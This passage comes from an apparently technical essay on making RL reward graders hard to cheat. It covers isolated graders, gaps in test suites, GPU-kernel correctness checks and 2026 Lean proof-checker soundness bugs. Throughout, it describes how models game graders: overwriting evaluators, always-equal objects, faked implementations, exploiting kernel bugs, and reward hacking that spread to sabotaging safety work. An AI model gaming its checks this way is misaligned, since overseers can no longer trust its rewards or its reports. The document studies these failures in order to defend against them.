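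The second requirement is that the expected answers, which should be secret, must not influence what the submission returns. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that broke this requirement by searching the running program for an answer the scorer had already calculated. Both requirements concern differences between two runs, with either different submissions or different answer keys, so a designer cannot establish either from the record of one run and has to argue from how the grader is built.

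### What models do with a grader they can reach

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) lists objects that compare equal to everything among the exploits that researchers deliberately make available to study reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what happens when training rewards such exploits. The researchers taught a pretrained model about several exploits, in most runs by training it on documents that described them. One was the always-equal object, another made the test process stop early and report success, and a third changed how the test runner recorded results. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to use the exploits, and it also began to misbehave on tasks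 that had no tests to pass. Given a coding task from a safety project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, though the model continued to hack.

Because the researchers had supplied the knowledge, their experiment provides little evidence of how often models discover such exploits unaided. Gupta and Joshi describe two relevant studies. In one, a small model tried to overwrite its evaluator and failed, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded in overwriting it. By the end, it was hacking in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems. In the other, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the test harness through reinforcement learning alone.

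### Moving the verdict out of the process

Running the submission in a separate process protects the grader's memory, but it does little good if the grader then bases its result on what that process prints. Ray built a deliberately buggy code grader that accepted 55.7% of wrong programs, including some that only printed the expected text, while a strict version accepted none of them.

SplitBench, a system by Houlamy and colleagues, separates running a submission from judging it. When a coding agent has finished, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed onto a clean copy of the original environment. There, a small adapter program runs the submission on the test inputs and returns the resulting values. A separate program holds the expected answers and compares the returned values with them. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets its own fresh environment.

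In the toy example, both kinds of zero would cross the boundary as the text "0" and earn 1/4. The submission still controls everything on its own side and can send back any values. But to pass, it has to send the correct absolute values, 3, 0, 2 and 7, for the inputs 3, 0, −2 and −7.

This works only if the data crossing the boundary is inert. Some file formats can run code when opened, and *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found graders that loaded agents' output in such a format. SplitBench accepts only a single value in JSON, a plain text format, and limits its size and fields. Even plain numbers can do damage if the judging code is poorly written. One early SplitBench task used a number in the submission's output to set how much memory to allocate, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

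AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two coding benchmarks to this design. Houlamy and colleagues scored the same work with the original and converted graders, which agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed.

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench none, but the second figure is less impressive than it looks, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a converted task only if it rejected its attacks. A later campaign is better evidence. An attacking model that could read all the grading code, but not the expected answers, completed 168 attempts, and 42 passed without solving the task:

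| How the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 33 |
| Answers that were already public | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 3 |
| Mistake in converting the task | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 |

The attacker had instructions not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls, so the zero does not cover those routes.

One of the faked implementations was for a task to make a library reject header values that contain line breaks. The submission left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that checked for a line break and reported a rejection. The returned values were correct and the reward depended only on them, so the non-interference condition held. But the condition doesn't cover the code that produces those values, which the task was meant to change.

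Grading in a separate environment also seems to matter more than strengthening the sandbox. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 419 recorded exploits and estimated what each of several defences would have prevented. Separate grading would have closed the exploit routes in 82–95% of affected tasks for four of their seven categories of weakness, while hardening the container's system permissions would have closed 2%. No form of isolation would have helped with graders that treat failures as passes or with tests that check the wrong thing.

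Model developers use this defence in training as well as in benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading patches in a separate environment during reinforcement learning and removing repository history that could reveal the answer. *AutoformBench* (2026) grades Lean proofs in a clean workspace, using the sandbox from the Comparator tool.

This approach makes grading less complete. SplitBench cannot grade tasks that produce a running service or have a speed target. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that graders without network access can fail a correct solution because it depends on different packages from the reference solution. In training, that correct solution would receive the same reward as a failed one.

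### Finitely many tests

A perfectly isolated grader still sees the submission's behaviour on only finitely many inputs. The function

f(n) = |n| + n(n − 3)(n + 2)(n + 7)

passes all four tests of the toy grader, because the product is zero at 0, 3, −2 and −7. At n = 1 it returns −47. The same construction works for any finite list of tests, so passing them never proves that a submission is correct on other inputs unless we know something more about it.

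Real test suites often leave much larger gaps. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in a dataset, and the original test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the output file. An attacker passed with a file containing every number below ten million. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid simulation task in which a 134-line program with no simulation grid got full marks. The program evaluated the exact solutions printed in the task's specification, which the tests used as their examples.

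*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how common such gaps are in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. A language model tried to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the issue, and Rajan compared each passing patch with the project's own fix by running both on further inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the project's fix. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. A test suite's percentage therefore means little unless the attacker is named. A patch that behaves differently is also not always wrong. The stronger attacker's patches differed on an input described in the issue on only 21.8% of tasks.

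Those attackers had been told to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, drawn from a set used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% differed from the real fix on a case the issue describes, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. No person checked the reviewer's judgments, and a second model's review would put the 6.9% figure somewhat higher.

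Hiding the tests makes it harder to aim at them, but a fixed hidden suite can still leak through the rewards over a long training run. Drawing fresh random inputs for each submission is better, and it allows a calculation. If a submission is wrong on a share e of the inputs that the grader draws from, it passes k independent tests with probability

(1 − e)ᵏ.

A submission that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 300 random tests about 5% of the time, and one that is wrong on one input in a million passes 99.97% of the time. Random testing therefore guards well against frequent errors but hardly at all against rare ones, such as a special case that the model inserted on purpose. This protection also depends on keeping the random seed secret. One of the wrong fixes in Rajan's training data recognised the test's seed and returned answers from a stored table.

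Adding tests can also make a suite fail correct code. A language model wrote extra tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of those tests failed the real fix.

### GPU kernels rewarded for speed

A *GPU kernel* (a third, unrelated use of the word) is a function that runs on many threads of a graphics processor at once. In the usual training task, the model receives a reference implementation written with the PyTorch library and must write a faster kernel that computes the same thing. The reference can produce the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write expected answers by hand.

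*Kevin* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on this task. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference, wrapped it in error handling, or inherited its method. The paper notes that when a model cannot yet write a working kernel, such submissions may be the only ones in their group with a positive reward, so GRPO strengthens them disproportionately.

Comparing outputs cannot detect a submission that copies the reference, because the copy computes the right function. The designers wanted a new implementation, so they restricted what the code could use, giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

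Such restrictions are hard to make complete in Python. An earlier system gave zero reward to code without the marker that identifies a kernel in the GPU language Triton. According to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), the model wrote a kernel with the marker but never called it. *TritonRL* (2025) notes that syntax checks miss submissions that call other code to do the computation. Rice's theorem rules out a complete check of arbitrary Python code, as it did for SafePyMC.

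Comparing outputs has weaknesses of its own, because correct kernels can round differently and the grader has to allow a tolerance. The original check in KernelBench, the standard benchmark for this task, uses five random inputs of one fixed shape and requires

|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 10,000 ordinary random numbers, every share is well below 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes a test that tolerates errors of up to 0.01.

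*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) ran KernelBench's check on 2,638 generated kernels. The check accepted 2,472, and a stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Of the rejected kernels, 958 failed a test that involves no tolerance, so the two verifiers differ in more than how closely outputs must match. With KernelBench's tolerance tightened a hundredfold, 1,263 kernels still passed its check and failed the stricter one.

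*Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted faults in correct kernels. The official check missed 16.9% of the faults that the researchers could demonstrate with at least one input. It missed 8.7% of ordinary arithmetic mistakes but 78.6% of faults in numerical precision. Varying the inputs more widely helps. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), tests with varied input shapes and a high-precision reference caught all nine buggy kernels in a small test set and rejected none of the 15 correct ones.

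When a grader also rewards speed, a function could store its outputs during the correctness check and return them instantly during the speed test. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) prevents this by generating inputs at grading time and using different ones for the two tests.

### Proving that the grader is isolated

A proof of non-interference would cover every submission, including tricks nobody has thought of. No published grader appears to have one. Zheng and colleagues come closest. They modeled the grading process in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program explored the finite model and confirmed that its safe configurations never reach a bad state, such as one in which the agent has modified the grader's files. This shows that the design is consistent but, as the researchers say, does not validate the actual containers and permissions.

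SplitBench's design should make a fuller proof easier, because the code that decides the verdict is small. It parses one JSON value, compares it with the expected one, and returns pass or fail. But a proof about this code would assume that the sandbox contains the submission, and SplitBench uses ordinary containers, which share the host's operating system. During an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents under evaluation exploited a known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of the host.

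Verified sandboxes exist. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a 2026 talk by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, describes a component of Amazon's cloud that keeps virtual machines apart. About 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle establish a form of non-interference, which means observers can learn about a machine's state only through permitted channels. The proofs also show that operations on one machine leave another's private state unchanged. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, notes that they assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports a similar result for a small operating system kernel on 64-bit Arm processors, also under stated assumptions.

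A designer could put the submission in one virtual machine and the judging code in another. The Nitro proofs would then cover the boundary between the two machines, but not the code that reads data sent across it, and they would not stop a designer from sending the expected answers to the submission's machine. The proofs also do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which normally include graphics processors.

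### Proving that submission and reference agree

Tests can prove a submission correct when the language it is written in is narrow enough. If submissions could only be polynomials of degree at most three, passing tests on four different inputs would prove that a submission squares its input, because two different polynomials of that degree agree on at most three inputs. For GPU kernels, tests have to be combined with proofs. *KernelMutate* (2026) mentions ProofWright, a system that proves kernels free of memory errors and race conditions but proves equivalence to a reference only for a restricted class of kernels that work on one element at a time.

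Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, reach more complicated kernels. Their system first runs a kernel repeatedly with artificial delays, to see whether its output depends on timing. An AI agent then rewrites both the submission and the reference as simpler programs with little or no parallelism, and translates those into Kuiper, a language designed for proofs. Finally, agents write a specification from the reference alone and prove that both Kuiper programs satisfy it. The argument is a chain:

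submission – simplified version – Kuiper version – specification – Kuiper version – simplified version – reference.

The two links next to the specification are proofs. The other four are tests, which require the outputs to match bit for bit on every input tried. Exact matching removes the need for a tolerance, but finite tests still can't rule out a mismatch on an untried input. If a submission misbehaved on one rare input and the agent left that case out of the simplified version, the tests would probably miss the difference.

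Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tried the system on kernels that GPT-5.6 had written and KernelBench's tests had accepted. Two were empty. A kernel that writes nothing can pass if its output memory still holds the reference's answer from an earlier calculation, which would break the rule that expected answers must not reach the submission's output. The system verified 11 of the 14 kernels that went through the full process. Two of the others used machine instructions that Kuiper lacks, and the third replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, which is not equal to it.

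The proofs treat floating-point numbers as approximations to real numbers and show that both programs compute the same real quantity, but they do not bound the rounding error. For example, a softmax can overflow if it does not subtract the largest input before taking exponentials. Over the real numbers, the versions with and without the subtraction are equal, so such a proof does not detect the difference.

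Verification took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, most of it spent on the specification and proof. At that rate, a training step with 160 submissions, as in the coin-flip experiments, would require about 380 hours of computing.

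## Proof checkers as the source of reward

A designer can get a stronger guarantee than any finite set of tests can give by rewarding a model only for formal proofs that a proof assistant accepts. The best-known models trained this way write proofs for Lean. Lean is also the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

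The reward is only as reliable as the proof checker. During 2026, people working with AI models found several bugs that made Lean accept false theorems.

### From text to verdict

Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The second line is a function that takes h, a proof of "p and q", and returns its two halves in the opposite order.

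Lean first parses this text into a syntax tree. A large program called the *elaborator* then fills in the details that the author left out. It works out the type of h and replaces the angle brackets with `And.intro`, the rule that combines a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of "a and b". The result is a *proof term*:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Finally, the *kernel*, a much smaller program, works out the type of this term and compares it with the statement. Here `And.intro h.right h.left` has type q ∧ p, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the elaborator had mistakenly kept the halves in their original order, the type would be p ∧ q and the kernel would reject the proof.

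Most real proofs call *tactics*, which are programs that build parts of the proof term. Anyone can write new tactics, notation and commands, and Lean runs their code during elaboration. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean language manual, warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions and compromise the user's computer. Elaborating a model's submission therefore carries the same risks as running its Python code. Lean's design accounts for this by having the kernel decide whether a proof is valid, whatever the elaborator has done.

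A kernel is sound if it accepts a proof only when the statement follows from the axioms. The proposition `False` has no proof, so a sound kernel rejects every term of that type. If a bug makes the kernel accept one, that term can be used to prove any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. A model that found such a term could use it on every problem and always get full reward, even when the statement is false. GRPO would reinforce this most strongly on the hardest problems, where the model rarely finds a legitimate proof. If the other seven answers in a group of eight all fail, the exploit has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.6.

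The kernel's rules are more trustworthy than its code. They form a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, which logicians have compared closely with set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) cites earlier proofs that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. It adds that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore mean that this extended set theory is inconsistent too. The failures described below were all in running code.

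### How Comparator checks a hostile proof

Lean programmers usually check a theorem by looking for two blue ticks beside it. *Validating a Lean Proof* considers this enough when everyone involved is honest. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and for the riskiest cases, such as competitions with large prizes, it recommends Comparator, a tool that the nonprofit Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Training a model against a proof checker is much like such a competition, except that the same contestant enters millions of times.

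To use Lean's *Comparator*, the designer writes a *challenge* file that contains the statement and a placeholder for the proof. The model writes a *solution* file that repeats the statement and proves it. Comparator's documentation describes the steps that follow.

Comparator first builds the solution in a sandbox, where submitted code can read the file system but can write to little beyond the project's build folder. This prevents a tactic from replacing the Lean installation or editing the checker.

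A second program, still inside a sandbox, exports the results as a plain list of definitions and proof terms, which contains no executable code. Using Lean's compiled files at this point would be dangerous because Lean programs load them directly into memory, where a malformed file could do damage.

Comparator then checks that the solution's statement, and every definition it depends on, matches the challenge. Without this check, a submission could redefine "prime" to mean "odd", copy the statement word for word, and prove something much easier. It could also change Lean's notation so that the same text meant something else. Comparator prevents both by comparing the exported terms.

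A submission could also declare its theorem as an axiom. Comparator rejects any proof that relies on axioms outside the designer's list, which normally contains Lean's three standard ones. This rule also excludes proofs with missing steps, because Lean records `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom. It also excludes *native evaluation*, in which Lean runs compiled code to do a calculation and accepts the answer without a proof the kernel can check.

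The last step replays the exported proofs through the kernel. The submission's code does not run in this process, so it cannot alter the kernel's memory or add theorems that the kernel never checked.

The remaining trusted base consists of the sandbox, the kernel, Comparator's own code, and the challenge file. The documentation adds the assumption that nobody has previously compiled the solution, or any other potentially hostile file, on the same machine. Training can easily violate this assumption, and one submission could then alter the challenge that a later submission has to meet. A training loop that checks hundreds of proofs per step therefore needs a clean environment for each proof.

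Comparator's guarantee is weaker when the challenge also leaves a definition for the model to fill in. Suppose the task is to settle whether a conjecture is true by defining an answer as "true" or "false" and proving it equivalent to the conjecture. A model can define the answer as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the documentation, solutions that fill in a definition always need a further check, possibly by a person.

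### An exploit from training, May 2025

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, produced some invalid proofs that passed its checker. In one, a key step used a command that searches Lean's library for suggestions, leaving the goal open. In the forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Jason Rute said he thought DeepSeek had relied too much on Lean's front end. If Lean drops an unfinished theorem, the kernel has nothing to check and reports no errors. The evaluator therefore has to confirm that the theorem exists, as Comparator now does.

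GasStationManager warned that training can reward such exploits without the trainers knowing. One proposed remedy was to plant *canaries*, statements known to be false, among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, the trainers know the checker is faulty without having to read the proof.

Canaries would be slow to catch a rare exploit. If a training step has 800 submissions, 8 of them for canaries, and one submission in 1,000 uses an exploit that works on any statement, then a canary catches it about once in 125 steps. If a tenth of submissions use it, canaries catch it in about 57% of steps. Canaries would be less reliable against a flaw like DeepSeek's because, as Rute pointed out, a model may not attempt a statement that is obviously false. GasStationManager worried that if trainers discard every model a canary catches, they may be left with models that have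 learned to avoid canaries.

Another proposal was to have a language model read the proofs without running Lean. GasStationManager tried this on the faulty proof with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the unfinished step. But they also rejected a valid proof whose chained tactics were hard to follow, and another forum user noticed that o3 had invented several type errors in the faulty one. A language model could therefore flag suspect proofs, but as the sole source of reward it would reject many correct ones.

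### The bugs of summer 2026

The next failures were in the kernel. Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) reports a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if hostile code ran in the same process. Such code could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the bug gave attackers no new capability. The bug did not affect Comparator.

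Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no placeholders, and the official kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted it.

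The disproof was false. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of *inductive types*, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel translates nested definitions into simpler helper types and checks those. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the translation dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put a malformed expression in that parameter and use it to derive a contradiction.

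No step of Comparator detected this bug. The malformed definition remained in the exported file, the statement matched, and the proof used only standard axioms. Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug through Comparator.

Lean's front end would have rejected the same definition if Kumar had written it in the ordinary way, so the exploit had to use code that passes it directly to the kernel. De Moura calls proposals to restrict such code misguided, because an attacker can write compiled files or alter memory instead, and soundness should not depend on an untrusted component. That argument is right for the kernel, but a restriction might still help a trainer by making the exploit harder for a model to stumble on. However, the trainer would have to recognise forbidden code in a language whose syntax a submission can change.

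The Collatz case led to a wider search for soundness bugs, in which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list six known or possible soundness bugs, including the two from July. According to the notes, two of the six affected Comparator.

More bugs followed within two weeks. The release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026) describe one in a function that checks whether an expression is a proposition. When the function could not determine this, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error, which disabled a safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of `False`.

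Another bug came from a shortcut in the kernel's equality test, which sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. To save time, the kernel stored its results and combined them, so after accepting a = b and b = c it also accepted a = c, even if a direct test of a and c would have failed. Its answer could therefore depend on what it had checked earlier. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

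The same release fixed errors outside the kernel's logic. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory, and an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Some Linux releases also used an old version of a library for large numbers that gives wrong results in rare cases. The runtime and the library are both part of the kernel's trusted base, although describing the kernel as a small program leaves them out.

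In September the security company Trail of Bits showed that the blue ticks can be wrong even when the kernel works correctly. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that displays the ticks in Lean 4.33.1. The proof exploits a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method.

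### What came from training

Only the DeepSeek case involved a model in training, and that exploit bypassed the kernel. People found most of the 2026 bugs by deliberately looking for them or trying to demonstrate them, usually with AI help. These discoveries show that strong models can find such bugs when asked, but not how often a model would find them during training.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He works on Lean's checkers, so he would probably have heard of a public case. But a laboratory might not publish a case it found in its own training runs, and outsiders do not know how OpenAI's models found every bug the company reported. The DeepSeek case doesn't contradict Breitner, because nobody in the forum thread had seen the model's reasoning, and Rute thought the model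 might have mistaken the faulty step for a legitimate one. Training can reinforce such a step whether or not the model recognises it as cheating.

The kernel bugs also look hard to trigger by chance. They required unusual code that passes a malformed definition to the kernel, and the Collatz proof needed two malformations at once to get past nanoda. A model that mostly writes ordinary tactics will rarely produce such code, but a model trained on security work, or on text that includes the post-mortems, starts much closer to producing it.

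### Several kernels at once

The standard advice is to check a proof with more than one kernel. This works only if at least one kernel rejects each false proof, and kernels with different bugs can still all accept the same one. In the Collatz case, Lean's official kernel failed to check one position in a definition, and another kernel, nanoda, did not verify a type name in one kind of expression. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that the official kernel ignored. Someone had reported and fixed nanoda's bug a week before the official kernel's bug was reported. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

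Requiring kernels to agree helps more in training than this example suggests. A person can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then combine the bugs into one exploit. But a model whose reward is 1 only when every kernel accepts gets nothing for exploiting a bug in just one, so training cannot reinforce that first step. Disagreement between kernels also helps the trainer notice mistakes. Moya and colleagues proved that a trainer cannot detect an evaluator's mistakes from the evaluator's own verdicts, and a second kernel provides information beyond those verdicts.

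Paulson (2026), who maintains a blog on Isabelle and other proof assistants, is sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had also failed in the Collatz case. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that OpenAI's system had found. This partly answers Paulson, because it shows that nanoda would have stopped those exploits. However, researchers were already looking for them, and no false proof had been in circulation for nanoda to expose.

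Paulson's main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants, the kernel has only a few basic rules, and other code derives definitions of inductive types from them. A bug in that code cannot create a contradiction, because every step still goes through the basic rules. These systems also need no stored proof terms, since only the kernel can create a value of the type "theorem". For a reward, however, stored proofs are useful because, as de Moura emphasises in his post-mortem, another process can check them out of reach of the submission's code.

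Lean's developers have since moved some way towards Paulson's position. Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones, together with proofs that the rebuilt version follows the expected rules. The tool caught both exploits of the equality shortcut.

Developers also share tests through the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison that had grown to 36 checkers by December 2026. One test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, contains the Collatz bug, so checkers should reject it. Of the 19 checkers in its results, 15 do. An older version of the official kernel and a program called "parse-only" accept it, and the other two return no verdict. The Arena makes known bugs unlikely to return, but it protects much less against unknown ones.

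### Checkers with proofs of their own

The remaining option is to prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. The longest-running attempt is Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, which combines a formal account of Lean's rules with a proof that a checker implements them. In July 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types. The checker's code for them was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug. De Moura says finishing this part of the proof would have exposed the bug. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the underlying theory, though nobody had published it.

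Another verified checker, con-leche, arrived sooner. De Moura (2026) announced it in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. `False` holds in no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm.

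| Checker | What someone has proved | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Nothing | Its code, Lean's runtime, the library for large numbers |
| nanoda | Nothing | Its code, the Rust compiler |
| lean4lean | Part of the checker | The unproved parts, Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | That set theory, the kernel that checked this proof, Lean's compiler and runtime |
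| con-ron | It follows con-leche's algorithm | The same set theory and kernel, Aeneas, the Rust compiler |

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The dependence on the official kernel is more awkward, because an AI model wrote the consistency proof and people had just found several bugs in the program containing the kernel that accepted it. A false proof would be accepted only because of an undiscovered bug, and checking the proof with other kernels makes that less likely. De Moura expects any remaining faults to be in the compiler or runtime, so he recommends using con-leche and con-ron together. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

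Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, or "the ultimate", Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write. Candle's correctness proof covers the machine code that runs, so users don't have to trust its compiler. They still have to trust the processor, the operating system, and the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. Switching from Lean to Candle would also mean giving up Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems.

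A single command in Lean now runs all five checkers in the table, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. Checking one proof this way takes a modest amount of time. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. In training, the time depends on how much of the library has to be rechecked for each submission, and de Moura says that external checkers cannot yet check a change without starting over. If all of Mathlib had to be rechecked for each of 800 submissions, con-leche alone would need about 22 hours per training step. A trainer might use one fast kernel for every submission and run the other checkers on a random sample, but this would reward some false proofs before anyone noticed a disagreement.

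### A bet on expert review

In September 2026 two specialists made a public bet of $256, to go to charity. One expects that within a year somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes the automated checker Comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find. The other, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, bets against it. Both expect more soundness bugs and expect some model to cheat by exploiting one.

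The first argument is about incentives. Proof assistants are an ideal source of reward, so companies will train on them heavily, and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. The flaw a model exploits could be almost anywhere, including in the physical behaviour of memory chips, and code can be very hard to judge by eye. A model that learned to defeat both the proof assistant's kernel and the laboratory's monitoring could probably deceive human readers too.

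The second argues that exploits are brittle. To escape notice, a malformed object has to look normal in every way that an expert might inspect it, and Lean offers many. For example, Lean reports an error at once when someone writes the bad definition in the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code. A program could apply this test to every definition in a proof. A text search can also find the commands that bypass normal elaboration, because they are distinctive. Experts can do all this safely because Comparator's exported file contains no code to run.

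I find the second argument persuasive for proofs of moderate size. But even the sceptic of the bet's premise concedes that a small exploit in a huge proof is different, and huge proofs are now common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

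The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has 175,187 modules, too many to read in two days. Sutherland (2026) checked it by machine in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Every module compiled, the five main theorems used only the standard axioms, and nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean all accepted the proof. Nanoda took less than 28 minutes. Confidence in a proof this large comes mainly from independent checkers and a statement short enough for people to read.

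The bet also matters less for rewards than for published mathematics. If experts find a flaw within 48 hours, review has succeeded, but a training run would have rewarded the proof within minutes and might have updated the model hundreds of times by then. Most submissions also never reach an expert.

The first bettor can also win with a subtly misstated theorem, which requires no bug in Lean. Better kernels would not prevent this. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted a deliberately misworded version of the Goldbach conjecture to Comparator's public website, and it passed all six kernel checks.

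## A sound checker with the wrong statement

All six kernels correctly accepted the proof of the misworded Goldbach conjecture, because it did establish the statement in the file. Program verifiers have the same limitation, since a submission can meet its specification on every input and still be useless if the specification leaves something out.

Readers can also be misled when nobody has misstated anything. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 of the mathematical results it released in October 2026. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting Xena, about 38 of these files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of its Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily think it proved the conjecture.

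### Sorting a list

Suppose the task is to sort a list of whole numbers, and the specification requires only that the output b be in order:

b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j.

A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A verifier will accept it and the reward will be 1.

The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Some ways of writing this requirement still allow wrong outputs. The table shows which outputs each version accepts when the input is [2, 1, 2].

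| Specification | [1, 2, 2] (correct) | [ ] | [1, 2] | [1, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ordered, same set of values | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Ordered, same set of values, same length | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Ordered, each value as often as in the input | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last version requires the output to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning the same elements in a possibly different order. The empty list now fails because the input contains 2 twice and the output doesn't contain it at all.

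No other cheat can return a wrong list either, because the specification allows exactly one output for each input. Two ordered lists with the same elements must both start with their smallest element. If we remove it from each, the remaining lists must also start with the same element. Repeating this to the end shows that the two lists are identical.

Few specifications determine the output so completely. If the list held records sorted by date, two records with the same date could appear in either order. Even for whole numbers, the specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one would meet it, though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

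### How statements go wrong

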